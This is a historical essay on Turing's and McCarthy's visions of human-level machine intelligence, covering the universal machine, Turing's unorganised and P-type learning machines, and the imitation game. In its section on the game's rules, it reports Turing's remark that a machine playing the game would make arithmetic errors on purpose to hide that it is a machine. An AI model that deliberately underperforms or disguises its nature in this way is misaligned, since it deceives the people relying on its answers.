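# Alan Turing's and John McCarthy's visions of machine general intelligence, and how far AI has come toward them

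## What the two men were asking for, and the machine that made the question possible

Artificial intelligence began as a plan to build machines that could do any intellectual work a person can do. Between 1947 and 1959, two mathematicians, Alan Turing in England and John McCarthy in the United States, each stated that aim and proposed a way to reach it. Turing wanted to build a simple machine and then teach it, roughly as adults teach a child. McCarthy wanted a program that would take in facts written in a logical language and work out what followed from them. Both proposals depend on an idea Turing published in 1936, before electronic computers existed: one machine, with the right instructions, can do the work of every other computing machine.

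Turing (1912–1954) spent the Second World War breaking German codes at Bletchley Park, where he designed the Bombe, a machine that searched for the settings of the Enigma cipher. In 1945 he joined the National Physical Laboratory to design an electronic computer. According to Copeland and Proudfoot in *Alan Turing, Father of the Modern Computer*, the laboratory wanted a calculator for the whole country, while Turing thought he was building a brain. In 1947 he gave the first public lecture to mention computer intelligence. He moved to Manchester the following year and died at 41, so he saw almost nothing of the research that followed.

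McCarthy (1927–2011) had much longer than Turing to work on the problem. In *John McCarthy* (2012), a memoir, his fellow AI researcher Nilsson writes that McCarthy taught himself calculus from college textbooks as a schoolboy in Los Angeles. McCarthy got the idea of intelligent machines at a symposium on brains and behaviour at the California Institute of Technology in September 1948, though when he looked through the proceedings many years later, he found no hint of it. He named the field in 1955, began the programming language Lisp in 1958, started an AI project at Stanford University in the 1960s, and was still lecturing on the same problem in his late seventies. Nilsson also interviewed him for the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of John McCarthy* (2007). When Nilsson spoke of computers that "imitate" intelligence, McCarthy objected to the word. He wanted computers to be intelligent,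 which for him meant able to do certain things, whether a human, a Martian or a mechanism did them.

### The universal machine

In the 1930s, a "computer" was a clerk who did calculations by following rules. Turing (1936), in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, broke the clerk's work into its smallest steps. His imaginary machine has a paper tape divided into squares, each blank or holding a single symbol, and a scanner that reads one square at a time. The machine is always in one of a finite number of conditions, now called states. Its state and the symbol under the scanner together determine what it does next, which can include printing or erasing a symbol, moving one square left or right, and changing state. Turing argued that these steps cover everything a person does when computing a number.

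His first example is a machine that prints 0 1 0 1 without end, with a blank square after each digit. Four rules, one for each state, define the whole machine. In state 1 it prints 0, moves right and goes into state 2. In state 2 it moves right and goes into state 3. In state 3 it prints 1, moves right and goes into state 4. In state 4 it moves right and returns to state 1.

Turing then turned the lines into symbols. He wrote state 1 as `DA`, state 2 as `DAA`, a blank as `D`, the digit 0 as `DC` and a move to the right as `R`, and he ended each line with a semicolon. The first line (state 1, blank, print 0, right, state 2) becomes `DADDCRDAA;`. Replacing each character with a digit gives 3133253117. Joined together, the four lines make one 47-digit number.

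A machine that can read symbols can therefore read a description of a machine. Turing designed one whose own table of rules never changes. If its tape starts with another machine's description, it works through that machine's steps and prints the same sequence. This single machine, called the *universal machine*, can carry out any computation when it has the right program.

Engineers at the time built different machines for different purposes. Even the first large electronic computers, such as the British Colossus (1944) and the American ENIAC (1945), needed people to re-route cables and set switches by hand for each new task. A *stored program*, kept in memory alongside the data, removes the need for rewiring. Copeland and Proudfoot say the first electronic computer to run a stored program did so in Manchester on 21 June 1948.

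McCarthy approached universality through programming. While writing a progress report on Lisp, due in January 1959, he wrote a function called eval that can carry out any Lisp program. He meant it as a mathematical exercise, to show that a universal function could be far easier to follow than a universal Turing machine. He told the Computer History Museum that mathematicians paid no attention to it. But a programmer named Steve Russell saw that eval would run Lisp programs on a real computer once he had rewritten it in machine language.

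### A wheel with three states

Turing returned to universality in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), this time to ask whether a computer could think. He considered *discrete-state machines*, which jump from one definite state to another with nothing in between. He admitted that no machine strictly does this, but a light switch is close enough. His example is a wheel that clicks round a third of a turn every second unless someone stops it with a lever, with a lamp that lights in one of the three positions.

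| | State q1 | State q2 | State q3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next state, wheel free | q2 | q3 | q1 |
| Next state, lever holding it | q1 | q2 | q3 |
| Lamp | off | off | on |

If the wheel starts in q1, turns freely for two seconds, is held for one and is then released, it goes to q2, then q3, stays in q3, and returns to q1. The lamp is off, on, on, off. Anyone with the table could predict this, and so could a computer that stored the current state, took the lever's position as input and looked up the next state. An observer who saw only the lamp could not tell whether the wheel or the program was controlling it.

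Turing measured a machine's *storage capacity* as the logarithm to base two of its number of states. In modern terms, this is the number of bits, or yes-or-no digits, needed to identify one state. The wheel's capacity is log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits. The Manchester computer of 1950 had about 2^165,000 states, so its capacity was about 165,000 bits, or some 20 kilobytes. Turing also counted the ways a clerk could fill 100 sheets of paper, each with 50 lines of 30 digits. There are 10^150,000, about as many as the states of three Manchester machines combined. The logarithm is convenient because when two machines are combined, their numbers of states multiply but their capacities add.

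A digital computer can mimic any discrete-state machine, just as it can mimic the wheel, provided it has enough storage and speed and a new program for each machine. Turing's argument relies heavily on this. If any discrete-state machine could do well in his test, then an ordinary digital computer with more storage, more speed and a suitable program could too, so he did not have to wonder whether some device not yet invented might think where computers could not.

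A brain, though, is not a discrete-state machine. Turing granted that a small error about the size of a nerve impulse may make a large difference to the output. He replied that a good imitation needs to give the right sort of answer, which may differ from the exact answer the original would give. A differential analyser, a machine that does not work in discrete steps, might give π as 3.13 one time and 3.15 another. A digital computer cannot predict which, but it can pick at random among values from 3.12 to 3.16 with suitable odds, and a questioner would find it very hard to tell the two machines apart. This argument is persuasive for typed answers, but it does not settle how much storage the imitation of a brain would take. Turing had only rough estimates of the brain's capacity, from 10^10 to 10^15 binary digits, and guessed that the true figure was towards the low end.

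Turing also proved in 1936 that no general procedure, and so no universal machine, can decide for every machine whether it will go on printing digits for ever. Some critics have taken results of this kind to show that people can do things computers cannot. McCarthy replied in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2007) that people cannot guarantee to solve every such problem either.

### Someone has to find the program

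Knowing that a computer could run a suitable program doesn't help anyone write one. Nobody could write out a table like the wheel's for the Manchester machine, because it would need about 10^50,000 columns. The program has to be a short set of rules that produces the same behavior as that table, and a person or some process has to find those rules.

This is why Turing judged in 1950 that the problem was "mainly one of programming". He estimated that he produced about a thousand digits of program a day, so about sixty people working steadily for fifty years might do the job if nothing had to be thrown away, but he wanted a quicker method. Almost sixty years later, McCarthy also saw programming as the difficulty. He thought the computers of the 1970s had already been fast enough, "if only we knew how to program them", though nobody could check that without the program.

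One quicker way is to let the machine learn from experience. Geffner (2018) describes the modern version in *Model-free, Model-based, and General Intelligence*. The programmer fixes the structure of a mathematical function but leaves some of its numbers adjustable. Training gradually changes these numbers so that the function's outputs come closer to the right answers or earn more reward. What the system learns is stored in these numbers rather than written by the programmer.

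Another way is to state the knowledge and have the machine reason from it. *Logical inference* means drawing a conclusion that must be true if the premises are true. In Turing's example, a machine is the pupil of a human teacher. It stores the facts that everything the teacher says is true and that the teacher says "Do your homework now". From these it infers "Do your homework now". Turing supposed that the builders had wired the machine to act on any command it classes as well established, so it starts the homework.

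Turing considered logic as well as learning, as his homework example shows. He thought one might build a complete system of inference into a learning machine or keep the machine as simple as possible, and he did not choose between them. McCarthy expected learning machines to work eventually, but he wanted knowledge in a form that people could read and add to. He had wanted this since his student days at Princeton, where he told the mathematician John von Neumann about a scheme to represent a brain and its surroundings as two finite automata, machines like the wheel but with many more states. Von Neumann urged him to write it up. McCarthy never did, because he could see no way to represent knowledge in the structure of such an automaton and decided the scheme was a bad idea. In lecture slides, McCarthy (2004) acknowledged that a learning or evolutionary system might reach human level without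 giving anyone the understanding that the logical approach would bring.

### What the terms mean

McCarthy called the goal *human-level AI*, meaning machines that can do whatever humans can do intellectually. In 2007 he wrote that the programs should solve problems and achieve goals in the world as well as humans. He had to define the goal by comparison with humans because he knew of no solid definition of intelligence that didn't refer to them.

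*Artificial general intelligence*, or AGI, is a later name for roughly the same goal. According to Wikipedia's article *Artificial general intelligence*, OpenAI, Google, xAI and Meta have all stated it as an aim. Definitions differ, so a claim that AGI has or has not arrived means little until the speaker specifies one.

A *narrow system* performs well at one kind of task but cannot transfer that ability to others. McCarthy's example was MYCIN, a 1974 program that diagnosed bacterial infections of the blood and suggested treatments. Within its limits, it did better than practising doctors. But it worked only with bacteria, symptoms and treatments, and had no representation of patients, hospitals, death or events in time, so its users had to supply the common sense. In *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense*, McCarthy (1983) called such programs "brittle", meaning that they are hard to extend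 beyond the scope their designers had in mind.

A *large language model* is a learner of the type Geffner describes, a neural network with a huge number of adjustable values. Its makers train it to predict text, then usually train it further to follow instructions and complete tasks. ChatGPT runs on models like this.

### Goal, criterion, design and date

People debating how far AI has come often fail to distinguish between the goal, the criterion for reaching it, the design for getting there and the expected date.

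Turing and McCarthy had roughly the same goal. Near the end of his 1950 paper, Turing hoped that machines would "eventually compete with men in all purely intellectual fields", which is close to what McCarthy meant by human-level AI.

Turing proposed the imitation game, in which a questioner, using only text, must tell a machine from a person. McCarthy accepted that a machine that passes is intelligent, but he called the test one-sided because a machine could be intelligent without knowing enough about humans to pass for one. Turing had also seen that a machine might think very differently from a person. He considered this a very strong objection but set it aside because it would not matter if a machine played the game well. For both men, then, passing is much better evidence of intelligence than failing is of its absence.

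In *From Here to Human-Level AI*, McCarthy credited Turing with the first scientific discussion of the goal, in 1947, but complained that the 1950 paper did not say what would have to be done to achieve it. That complaint is too harsh, because the paper's last section proposes a *child machine*, a program that starts with little knowledge and acquires the rest through teaching and experience. Turing had already tried teaching a small one, though he had no worked-out plan for the child's program. McCarthy's design, the *Advice Taker*, was a program that would improve as people told it facts and it drew logical conclusions from them. Engineers could also reach the goal by some other route, which would vindicate neither design.

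In his 1950 paper, Turing predicted that machines would play the imitation game well in about fifty years, but he gave no date there for machines that compete in every intellectual field. McCarthy declined to give any date. In 2004 he wrote "Maybe 5 years. Maybe 500 years," because he thought the work most likely needed fundamental new ideas, which nobody can schedule. A missed date reflects badly on the forecaster's judgment, but it is only weak evidence against the goal or the design.

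## Turing's first plan for a machine that learns, 1947 and 1948

On 20 February 1947 Turing lectured to the London Mathematical Society on the Automatic Computing Engine, or ACE, the computer he was designing for the National Physical Laboratory. Most of the lecture, which survives in a copy of his typescript in the Turing Archive (*AMT/B/1*), deals with memory, arithmetic and punched cards. He turned to machine intelligence at the end, introducing it through the objection that a computer can only do what its instructions tell it to do.

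Turing agreed that people had so far used computers only for jobs they had thought out in detail, but he saw no need for that to continue. A computer that keeps its program in memory can change the program as it runs. He imagined a machine whose first instructions allowed it to modify them when there was good reason. After a time the instructions might have changed beyond recognition while the machine still produced the results its builders wanted, perhaps more efficiently, and in a way they had not foreseen. He compared such a machine to a pupil who has learnt much from a teacher and added much more by his own work, and he felt obliged to call it intelligent.

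Turing thought it would probably be quite easy to write a program for the ACE that could beat an average chess player, but he wanted "a machine that can learn from experience." Letting the machine rewrite its instructions made such learning possible. He admitted that this was not much progress, and in 1947 he had no rule for deciding which changes the machine should make.

### Fair play for machines

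Turing also answered the objection that results like his own of 1936 show that people are superior to computers. For certain logical systems, no machine can separate all the provable formulas from the unprovable ones, so a machine built to do this must sometimes fail to answer. According to the objection, a mathematician would keep looking for new methods of proof and ought to reach a decision about any formula eventually.

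Turing replied that the theorem covers only machines that never give a wrong answer. If the builders let a machine make occasional mistakes, it need not leave questions unanswered. Mathematicians also make mistakes when they try new techniques, and their colleagues forgive them and let them try again. He asked for the same "fair play" for machines: "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent." Because a mathematician has had years of training, he also thought it unfair to expect a machine to build up its own instructions without any contact with people. Chess appealed to him partly because an opponent's moves supply that contact automatically.

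The reply removes the objection, since a theorem about infallible machines cannot rule out intelligence in fallible ones. But it gives no reason to expect intelligence from a machine that makes mistakes. A year later Turing came closer with an example in which the same habit of mind leads to both a success and a mistake. A teacher asks the young Carl Friedrich Gauss, later a great mathematician, to add 15 + 18 + 21 and so on up to 54. Gauss sees that the numbers rise in equal steps and at once writes down 483. The teacher then sets several similar sums, followed by one that begins 23 + 34 + 45 but has 112 instead of 111 as its ninth number. Gauss might use his shortcut and get it wrong, while a duller child who added the numbers one by one would not.

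### A brain without a body

In the middle of 1947, with little progress on building the ACE, Turing asked for a year's leave in Cambridge. Sir Charles Darwin, the laboratory's director, explained in a letter that July that the ACE had so far been meant for work like that of the lower parts of the brain. Turing, he wrote, wanted to see how much of the work of the higher parts a machine could do, and whether it could learn by experience. Turing wrote up the results in the summer of 1948 in a report called *Intelligent Machinery*. Copeland, who edited it for *The Essential Turing*, calls the report the first manifesto of artificial intelligence.

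One way to build a thinking machine, Turing wrote, would be to replace a man part by part, with cameras for eyes, microphones for ears and some sort of electronic brain. To find things out for itself, the creature would have to roam the countryside, which he considered a serious danger to the ordinary citizen, and it would still have no contact with food, sex or sport. He thought this was probably the "sure" way, and far too slow. He preferred a brain with no body and at most the organs of sight, speech and hearing, and he looked for subjects on which such a brain could exercise its powers. He listed five:

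- games, such as chess, noughts and crosses, bridge and poker
- the learning of languages
- translation
- cryptography
- mathematics

He chose fields mainly for how little contact with the world they require. A chess machine only has to distinguish positions and announce its moves. Cryptography requires just as little contact, and translation and mathematics only somewhat more, provided the mathematics does not use many diagrams. Turing expected the most from cryptography, which he knew from the war. He likened a codebreaker to a physicist, with the cipher system corresponding to the laws of the universe, the intercepted messages to the evidence, and the key for the day to an important physical constant. Cryptography has the advantage that a machine working in discrete steps can handle its subject matter very easily.

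Turing thought that learning a language would be the most impressive of the five, because it is the most human. But he feared that it depended too much on sense organs and movement to be feasible. Large language models have since learned languages without either, by training on text.

### Networks wired at random

A machine fresh from the factory could not compete with a university graduate who had spent twenty years among other people, so Turing proposed educating it. He called this *interference*, meaning any outside influence that changes how a machine behaves. He wanted to start with a machine that had very little organisation and see whether a teacher could give it more.

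Turing started with the *unorganised machine*, which is built largely at random from standard parts. In the simplest kind, the *A-type*, the parts are identical units with two inputs, each from a randomly chosen unit. Every unit is in state 0 or 1. At each tick of a central clock, a unit becomes 0 if both its sources were 1 at the previous tick, and 1 otherwise. Logicians call this operation NAND, short for "not and", and enough of these units can be combined to perform any operation on 0s and 1s.

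A three-unit network is small enough to follow by hand. Suppose unit 1 takes its inputs from itself and unit 2, unit 2 from itself and unit 3, and unit 3 from itself and unit 1. If the units start at 1, 1, 0, then at the next tick unit 1 becomes 1 − (1 × 1) = 0, unit 2 becomes 1 − (1 × 0) = 1 and unit 3 becomes 1 − (0 × 1) = 1. The table shows the rest of this run and a second run from a different start.

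| Tick | Units 1, 2, 3, starting from 1 1 0 | Units 1, 2, 3, starting from 1 0 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 1 0 | 1 0 0 |
| 1 | 0 1 1 | 1 1 1 |
| 2 | 1 0 1 | 0 0 0 |
| 3 | 1 1 0 | 1 1 1 |
| 4 | 0 1 1 | 0 0 0 |

From 1 1 0 the network repeats every three ticks, but from 1 0 0, with the same wiring, it soon alternates between all ones and all zeros. Any A-type network must eventually repeat itself, because *N* units have only 2^*N* combinations of states, which is eight here. Turing's own example had five units, so 32 combinations, and after three ticks it began alternating between two of them. He expected large networks to behave in very complicated ways, and thought A-type networks were about the simplest possible model of a nervous system with randomly arranged neurons.

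Turing's *B-type* network adds a small circuit to every connection between units so that a teacher can adjust the connections, which an A-type network doesn't allow. Each circuit contains a pair of units that hold its setting. In one setting, the circuit passes signals on with 0 and 1 swapped. In another, it sends out a constant 1, whatever comes in. This in effect cuts the connection, because a unit that receives 1 on one side and *y* on the other outputs 1 − (1 × *y*), which depends on *y* alone. The circuit can also alternate between the two. Turing drew a randomly chosen B-type network with seven such connections. With four cut and the other three set to swap, it passes signals from one end to the other with a delay of four ticks.

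Turing claimed that a B-type network with enough units and suitable settings could do any job and even become a universal machine. He said a proof might be of some interest but did not give one. Copeland and Proudfoot (1996), in *On Alan Turing's Anticipation of Connectionism*, showed that the claim is false as he stated it, because no B-type network can compute *exclusive or*, which gives 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A unit with two connections that swap 0 and 1 outputs 1 − (1 − *x*)(1 − *y*), which is 1 if either *x* or *y* is 1. Units connected this way can copy or merge one another's signals but never reverse them, and exclusive or needs some signals reversed and others left alone. Putting two of the circuits in each connection, one after the other, fixes this, because two swaps cancel out and the signal can also pass unchanged.

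Nobody outside a basic B-type machine can alter its settings. Turing sketched a version with two extra input lines for every connection, which would let a teacher set each connection directly. He was more interested in machines that a teacher could organise through only one or two lines in total, because he thought people learn in a similar way. He pointed out that the French and the English speak differently because they were trained differently, not because different parts of their brains developed. He suggested that an infant's cortex is an unorganised machine, and that upbringing organises it.

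### Pleasure and pain

The training of a child depends largely on rewards and punishments, so Turing gave his *P-type* machine one input for pleasure and another for pain. The machine resembles those in his 1936 paper rather than a network. It has numbered states, which he called situations, but it has no tape, and much of its table of rules is blank at the start. When the machine reaches a blank, it chooses at random between 0 and 1 and enters the choice in the table tentatively. A pain signal erases all the tentative entries, and a pleasure signal makes them permanent.

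Turing's small example had a memory unit and an extra input line. Copeland and Proudfoot give a simpler table with five situations:

| Situation | Entry in the table | Visible action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | uncertain | A |
| 2 | definite 0 | B |
| 3 | tentative 1 | B |
| 4 | uncertain | A |
| 5 | definite 1 | B |

From situation number *s*, an entry of 0 sends the machine to the situation whose number is the remainder when 2*s* is divided by 5. An entry of 1 does the same with 2*s* + 1.

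Suppose the machine starts in situation 2 and its teacher wants it to do only A. It does B and goes to situation 4. There it does A, finds no entry, draws a 0 at random and writes it in as a tentative entry. Twice 4 is 8, which leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 5, so the machine goes to situation 3, does B and returns to 2. Left alone, it would repeat B, A, B indefinitely. When it is back in situation 2, the teacher applies pain, which wipes the tentative entries for situations 3 and 4. The machine goes to 4 again, does A, and this time draws a 1. Twice 4 plus 1 is 9, which leaves a remainder of 4, so it stays in situation 4 and does A again. The teacher applies pleasure, which makes the tentative 1 definite, and the machine does A forever.

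The pain signal also erased the entry for situation 3, whether or not that entry was at fault. This hardly matters in a table of five situations, but in a large table a teacher would keep erasing useful entries.

Turing's most ambitious experiment was to organise a P-type machine into a universal machine. He first had to supply an external memory, because he found the P-type's own scattered memory units too awkward to use. The machine had about 1,000 situations and existed only as rules he worked through with pencil and paper. He began with continuous pain, so that no tentative entry could last, and watched several thousand steps until he could tell from the machine's actions which situation it was in. After further observation, he reconstructed the whole table and worked out which entries would turn it into a universal machine. He then let the machine wander through its situations, giving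 pleasure for each right choice and pain for each wrong or irrelevant one, until the table matched his plan.

In the finished machine, each instruction names four places in memory. The machine reads the digits *p* and *q* from the first two, writes 1 − *pq* in the third, and gets its next instruction from the fourth. Every A-type unit performs this same operation, which, repeated often enough, can carry out any computation that fits in the memory.

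Turing called his method "perhaps a little disappointing", and he was right. The teacher first had to map the machine and decide what every part of it should do, which nobody does with a child's brain. He had done nearly all the thinking himself, and used the signals only to copy his solution into the machine. When Turing mentioned in 1950 that he had taught a few things to a child machine, he was probably referring to this experiment.

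Turing had hoped to see a P-type machine that was trained to add and later to multiply reuse its addition routine in multiplication. He could picture in some detail how that might happen, but he could not run experiments large enough to see it. He started on teaching methods closer to those used with children, but found the paperwork too laborious. He proposed programming both the machine and a definite "teaching policy" into an electronic computer, letting the whole system run, and then stepping in like a school inspector to check its progress.

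### Discipline, initiative and search

A universal machine has perfect discipline, meaning that it carries out any order it can interpret, however ridiculous. Turing remarked that a person organised like that would have no common sense. He thought intelligence also needs *initiative*, which he could define only as whatever intelligence needs besides discipline. He wanted researchers to try two approaches. One was to start with a fully disciplined computer and gradually let it make more choices of its own. The other was to start with an unorganised machine and try to bring out discipline and initiative together.

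To make the idea of initiative more definite, Turing considered problems of the form "find a number *n* such that...". These include far more than arithmetic, because every possible program can be given a number, and searching for a program that does a certain job then means searching for a number. The crudest method is to test 1, 2, 3 and so on, which is hopeless when the answer normally lies somewhere between 2^1,000 and 2^1,000,000. Turing suggested building a system of logic into the computer and having it work through possible proofs until it proved a theorem that gave the answer. He used the term *intellectual search* for a brain's search for a combination with particular properties, and he expected further research on machine intelligence to be largely about such searches. His plan for a learning machine therefore included an early version of the logic-based approach that McCarthy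 later took up.

Turing added two kinds of search that extend beyond the individual brain. *Genetical* or evolutionary search is for a combination of genes, and the test is survival. In *cultural search*, the human community as a whole looks for new techniques. A person absorbs other people's techniques for some twenty years, then perhaps makes a few discoveries and passes them on. Turing thought that an isolated person develops no intellectual power. For the same reason, he doubted that a wolf born with a human cortex would gain much from it, unless it belonged to a community of wolves that could already talk.

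Turing wrote only two sentences about evolutionary search, and described no way of applying it to his unorganised machines. Some later readers see more in the passage. *Evolutionary Turing in the Context of Evolutionary Machines* (2013) goes too far in crediting him with proposing genetic algorithms, programs that breed and select candidate solutions, for use in these machines.

### A game of chess between two rooms

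Turing ends the report by suggesting that intelligence depends partly on the observer. If we can explain and predict what something does, we are not much tempted to call it intelligent, so a person who has worked out its rules may disagree with one who has not about whether it is intelligent.

Turing described a small experiment on this point. It needs three people, A, B and C, and a *paper machine*, his name for a set of written rules that a person carries out exactly. A and C are rather poor chess players, and B, preferably a mathematician who also plays chess, works the paper machine. C plays against either A or the paper machine, with the moves passed between two rooms, and may find it quite difficult to tell which. Turing said he had done a less idealised version of this experiment, but he gave no results. In the same year he and the economist David Champernowne devised a set of chess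 rules called the Turochamp, which, according to Copeland and Proudfoot, beat Champernowne's wife, a beginner.

The set-up has the main features of the imitation game that Turing published two years later: a hidden opponent, a narrow channel between the rooms and a person who has to guess. Unlike the interrogator in the later game, C learns only how the opponent plays chess, and a program can play passable chess without being able to do anything else. In 1948 Turing used the experiment to show how judgments of intelligence depend on the judge, and did not offer it as a criterion for thinking.

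### The "schoolboy's essay"

Donald Michie, a friend from Bletchley Park, remembered Turing worrying about what his superiors would think of the report: "A bit thin for a year's time off!" After Turing had left for Manchester, Darwin called it a "schoolboy's essay" and judged it unsuitable for publication.

The laboratory did not publish the report in 1948 because of Darwin's verdict, and Turing did not publish it elsewhere in the six years before he died. Copeland and Proudfoot attribute this to his lukewarm interest in publication. He may also have felt less need to publish it after his 1950 paper, which *The Alan Turing Internet Scrapbook* recommends reading as the successor to the lecture and the report, though those two contain more technical detail. Christopher Evans and Anthony Robertson, who worked at the laboratory, printed the report in 1968 in a collection on cybernetics. Another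 edition followed in 1969, but Copeland notes that its many errors left one passage making no sense and that its editors misdated the report to 1947.

### How far it anticipated neural networks

Copeland and Proudfoot argue that Turing was probably the first person to think of building computing machines from simple, neuron-like units connected largely at random. They see this as anticipating *connectionism*, the study of computing with networks of artificial neurons. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts had analysed networks of two-state neurons in 1943, but they said little about learning, except that a network with fixed connections could mimic its effects. Turing asked how a teacher could organise a network that began with random connections, and proposed simulating both the network and the teaching on a computer. On these points, the claim that he was first seems sound.

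Turing lacked a good way to train the network. A modern neural network's adjustable numbers are mostly *weights*, one for each connection. A small change in a weight usually makes a small change in the output, so training can improve the network gradually. A B-type connection is either swapping or cut, and switching one can disrupt everything downstream. Turing also had no procedure for choosing how to set the connections. His rule of pleasure and pain belonged to the P-type, which has no neurons. Justin Leiber, the philosopher who first suggested to Copeland and Proudfoot that Turing had anticipated connectionism, believed that Turing used weights, but Copeland and Proudfoot disagreed.

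Turing never simulated his networks. When a suitable computer reached Manchester in 1951, he used it to study how patterns form in growing plants and animals, a problem he found easier to make progress on than the brain. His former colleagues Donald Davies and Michael Woodger built a device with six artificial neurons in 1949, and showed it on BBC television imitating simple learning in an octopus. In 1954, Belmont Farley and Wesley Clark at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran the first computer simulation of a neural network, training networks of up to 128 units with weighted connections to recognise simple patterns. They had never heard of Turing's networks, and Frank Rosenblatt, whose *perceptron* of 1957 became the model for much later work, seems not to have heard of them either.

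Others have since tried out Turing's machines. *Evolving A-Type Artificial Neural Networks* (2011) reports that Christof Teuscher took up the networks in 2001 and trained them with evolutionary algorithms. These algorithms need no weights because they can vary whole networks and keep the better ones. Teuscher's tasks included simple pattern classification, according to *Toward Turing's A-type Unorganised Machines in an Unconventional Substrate* (2012). So Turing's networks can be useful, given a training method that he did not have.

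The P-type has a better claim to have anticipated *reinforcement learning*, training in which behaviour that earns reward becomes more likely. The likeness is loose, since pleasure in Turing's machine fixes a choice permanently instead of making it more likely. In *Artificial Intelligence Using P-Type Unorganised Machines*, Rouly tested the scheme on simulated mice that had to find food by smell. He added a library of suitable behaviours and a hunger drive, so the results were not due to Turing's rule alone. All 255 mice in a control group that could smell but not learn died. Most of the 255 that could learn also died, after about 2,900 movements on average. Three were still alive at around 20,000 movements, when Rouly ran out of time and stopped them. The tables of these three showed that they had learned to stay near the food and not to explore.

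## Turing's imitation game, child machine and forecasts, 1950 to 1952

Turing's 1947 lecture and 1948 report reached few people. He made his public case for thinking machines in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, which he wrote after a year of argument and published in the philosophy journal *Mind* in October 1950. *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment* (Gonçalves, 2024) traces much of the paper to three critics. One, the physicist and computer pioneer Douglas Hartree, had objected to the term "electronic brain" since 1946. In 1949 he backed his objection with a remark Ada Lovelace had made a century earlier about the Analytical Engine, Charles Babbage's unfinished mechanical computer. Another, the Manchester brain surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson, said in a lecture that June that no machine would equal a brain until it could write a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it had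 felt. Turing told *The Times* that this was a little unfair, since a machine's sonnet would appeal more to another machine.

The third critic was Michael Polanyi, a chemist and philosopher who helped organise two seminars on mind and machine in Manchester that autumn. Polanyi thought chess showed little about intelligence, since anyone can write out its rules in full. Turing had used chess in his 1948 experiment, and Gonçalves suggests that Turing moved to conversation partly to answer this criticism.

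### The rules of the game

Turing opened the paper with the question "Can machines think?" Answering it would require definitions of "machine" and "think". He wrote that if the definitions followed common usage, the question would have to be settled by an opinion poll, which he thought absurd. Common usage also made "thinking machine" close to a contradiction, since a dictionary of the time contrasted a machine with a being that has life, consciousness and will. Turing therefore replaced the question, within a paragraph, with one about a game.

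A man, a woman and an interrogator play the first version of the game. The interrogator sits in a separate room, knows the other two only as X and Y, and tries to work out from their typed answers which is the man. The man tries to make the interrogator guess wrong. If asked about his hair, he might say that his longest strands are about nine inches long. The woman tries to help, probably by telling the truth, but insisting that she is the woman does little good because the man can type the same thing. Then a machine takes the man's part. Turing's new question was whether the interrogator would go wrong as often as before.

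The man's results therefore set the standard for the machine, as Copeland points out. If interrogators mix up the man and the woman in 40 games out of 100, a machine that also causes 40 mistakes in 100 games has done as well as the man. Some commentators are probably wrong to conclude that the machine has to pass for a woman, because a few pages later Turing gives the other part to a man, and in 1952 he spoke of a machine that pretends to be a man.

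Turing used typed questions to separate a person's intellectual abilities from the physical ones, because he did not want to penalise a machine for failing to shine in beauty competitions. The interrogator may ask about almost any subject. In Turing's sample dialogue, the witness declines to write a sonnet about the Forth Bridge, saying it never could write poetry. It takes about 30 seconds to add 34,957 to 70,764 and answers 105,621, which is 100 too low. It then solves a simple chess problem in 15 seconds. Turing does not comment on the wrong sum there, but he later explains that a machine programmed for the game would make mistakes on purpose, because perfect arithmetic would reveal that it was a machine.

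Turing also had to decide which machines could play. He wanted to allow any engineering technique, even one so experimental that the builders could not describe how their machine worked, but to exclude people born in the usual way. These wishes conflict because biological engineering might one day produce a complete person from a single skin cell. He therefore admitted only digital computers, a restriction that matters little if a digital computer can mimic any other discrete-state machine. He asked whether there are "imaginable" computers that would do well, not whether the computers of 1950 would.

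### Definition, criterion or thought experiment

Many later writers, McCarthy among the first, have taken Turing to define thinking as success in this game. In 1956 McCarthy and the mathematician Claude Shannon called success in the game a definition of thinking, and objected that a machine could satisfy it by looking up a stored reply to every possible input, which is not what people mean by thinking.

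Copeland replies that Turing offered a criterion for thinking rather than a definition, and that it works in only one direction. Someone who breathes without help is alive, but a person can be alive without doing so. Similarly, a machine that plays the game well thinks, but one that plays badly might think too. A definition would have to hold in every imaginable world, including one with room for McCarthy and Shannon's enormous table of replies, whereas a criterion only has to work in this world, where no computer could store the table or search it in time. Turing's own statements support Copeland's reading. He admitted in the paper that a machine might think in a way too unlike ours to win the game, and he said on the radio in 1952 that he did not want to define thinking.

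Gonçalves (2020), in *Machines will think*, goes further and argues that the game can only have been a thought experiment, an imagined trial that need not be carried out to serve its purpose. Turing's paper never fixes the rules. The players are first a man and a woman, then a machine and a woman, a machine and a man, or two machines, and Turing doesn't say how many interrogators there are. Gonçalves sees in this the physicist Ernst Mach's method of changing the conditions little by little. Mach's example is a stone that falls from greater and greater heights, until it is as far away as the moon and the moon itself seems to be falling. Robin Gandy, Turing's student and friend, thought that Turing meant the paper less as philosophy than as propaganda. He remembered Turing reading passages aloud with a smile and sometimes a giggle.

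This explains the loose rules well, but it goes too far to say that Turing had no real trial in mind. He wrote that the only really satisfactory support for his forecast would be to wait until the end of the century and then do the experiment. Gonçalves treats that sentence as rhetoric in favour of research on learning machines. Yet the forecast contains a percentage and a time limit, which would be odd in a purely imaginary trial, and in 1952 Turing added rules about juries and repeated judgments. In *Passed the Turing Test*, Gonçalves (2024) also quotes Mach's remark that thought experiments often prepare the way for physical ones. That seems the best description of the game, since nobody could have played it with a computer in 1950 but Turing expected that people eventually would.

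### Seventy per cent after five minutes

Turing predicted that in about fifty years people would be able to program computers with a storage capacity of about 10^9 bits to play the imitation game well enough that an average interrogator would have at most a 70 per cent chance of making the right identification after five minutes of questioning.

An interrogator who always guessed would be right half the time. One who recognised the machine in 40 games out of 100 and guessed in the other 60 would be right 70 per cent of the time, since half the guesses would be correct. The average interrogator in Turing's forecast could therefore still do noticeably better than chance. Turing did not call 70 per cent a pass mark, and the figure differs from the comparison with the man-woman game that he had proposed eight pages earlier.

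The storage he asked for is 125 megabytes, about 6,000 times the capacity of the Manchester computer and half his estimate for the text of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. He thought that the brain probably uses most of its capacity to store visual impressions and very little for the higher kinds of thinking, so he would have been surprised if the game needed more, "at any rate against a blind man". Speed did not worry him, because the parts of a computer that correspond to nerve cells already worked about a thousand times faster than the cells.

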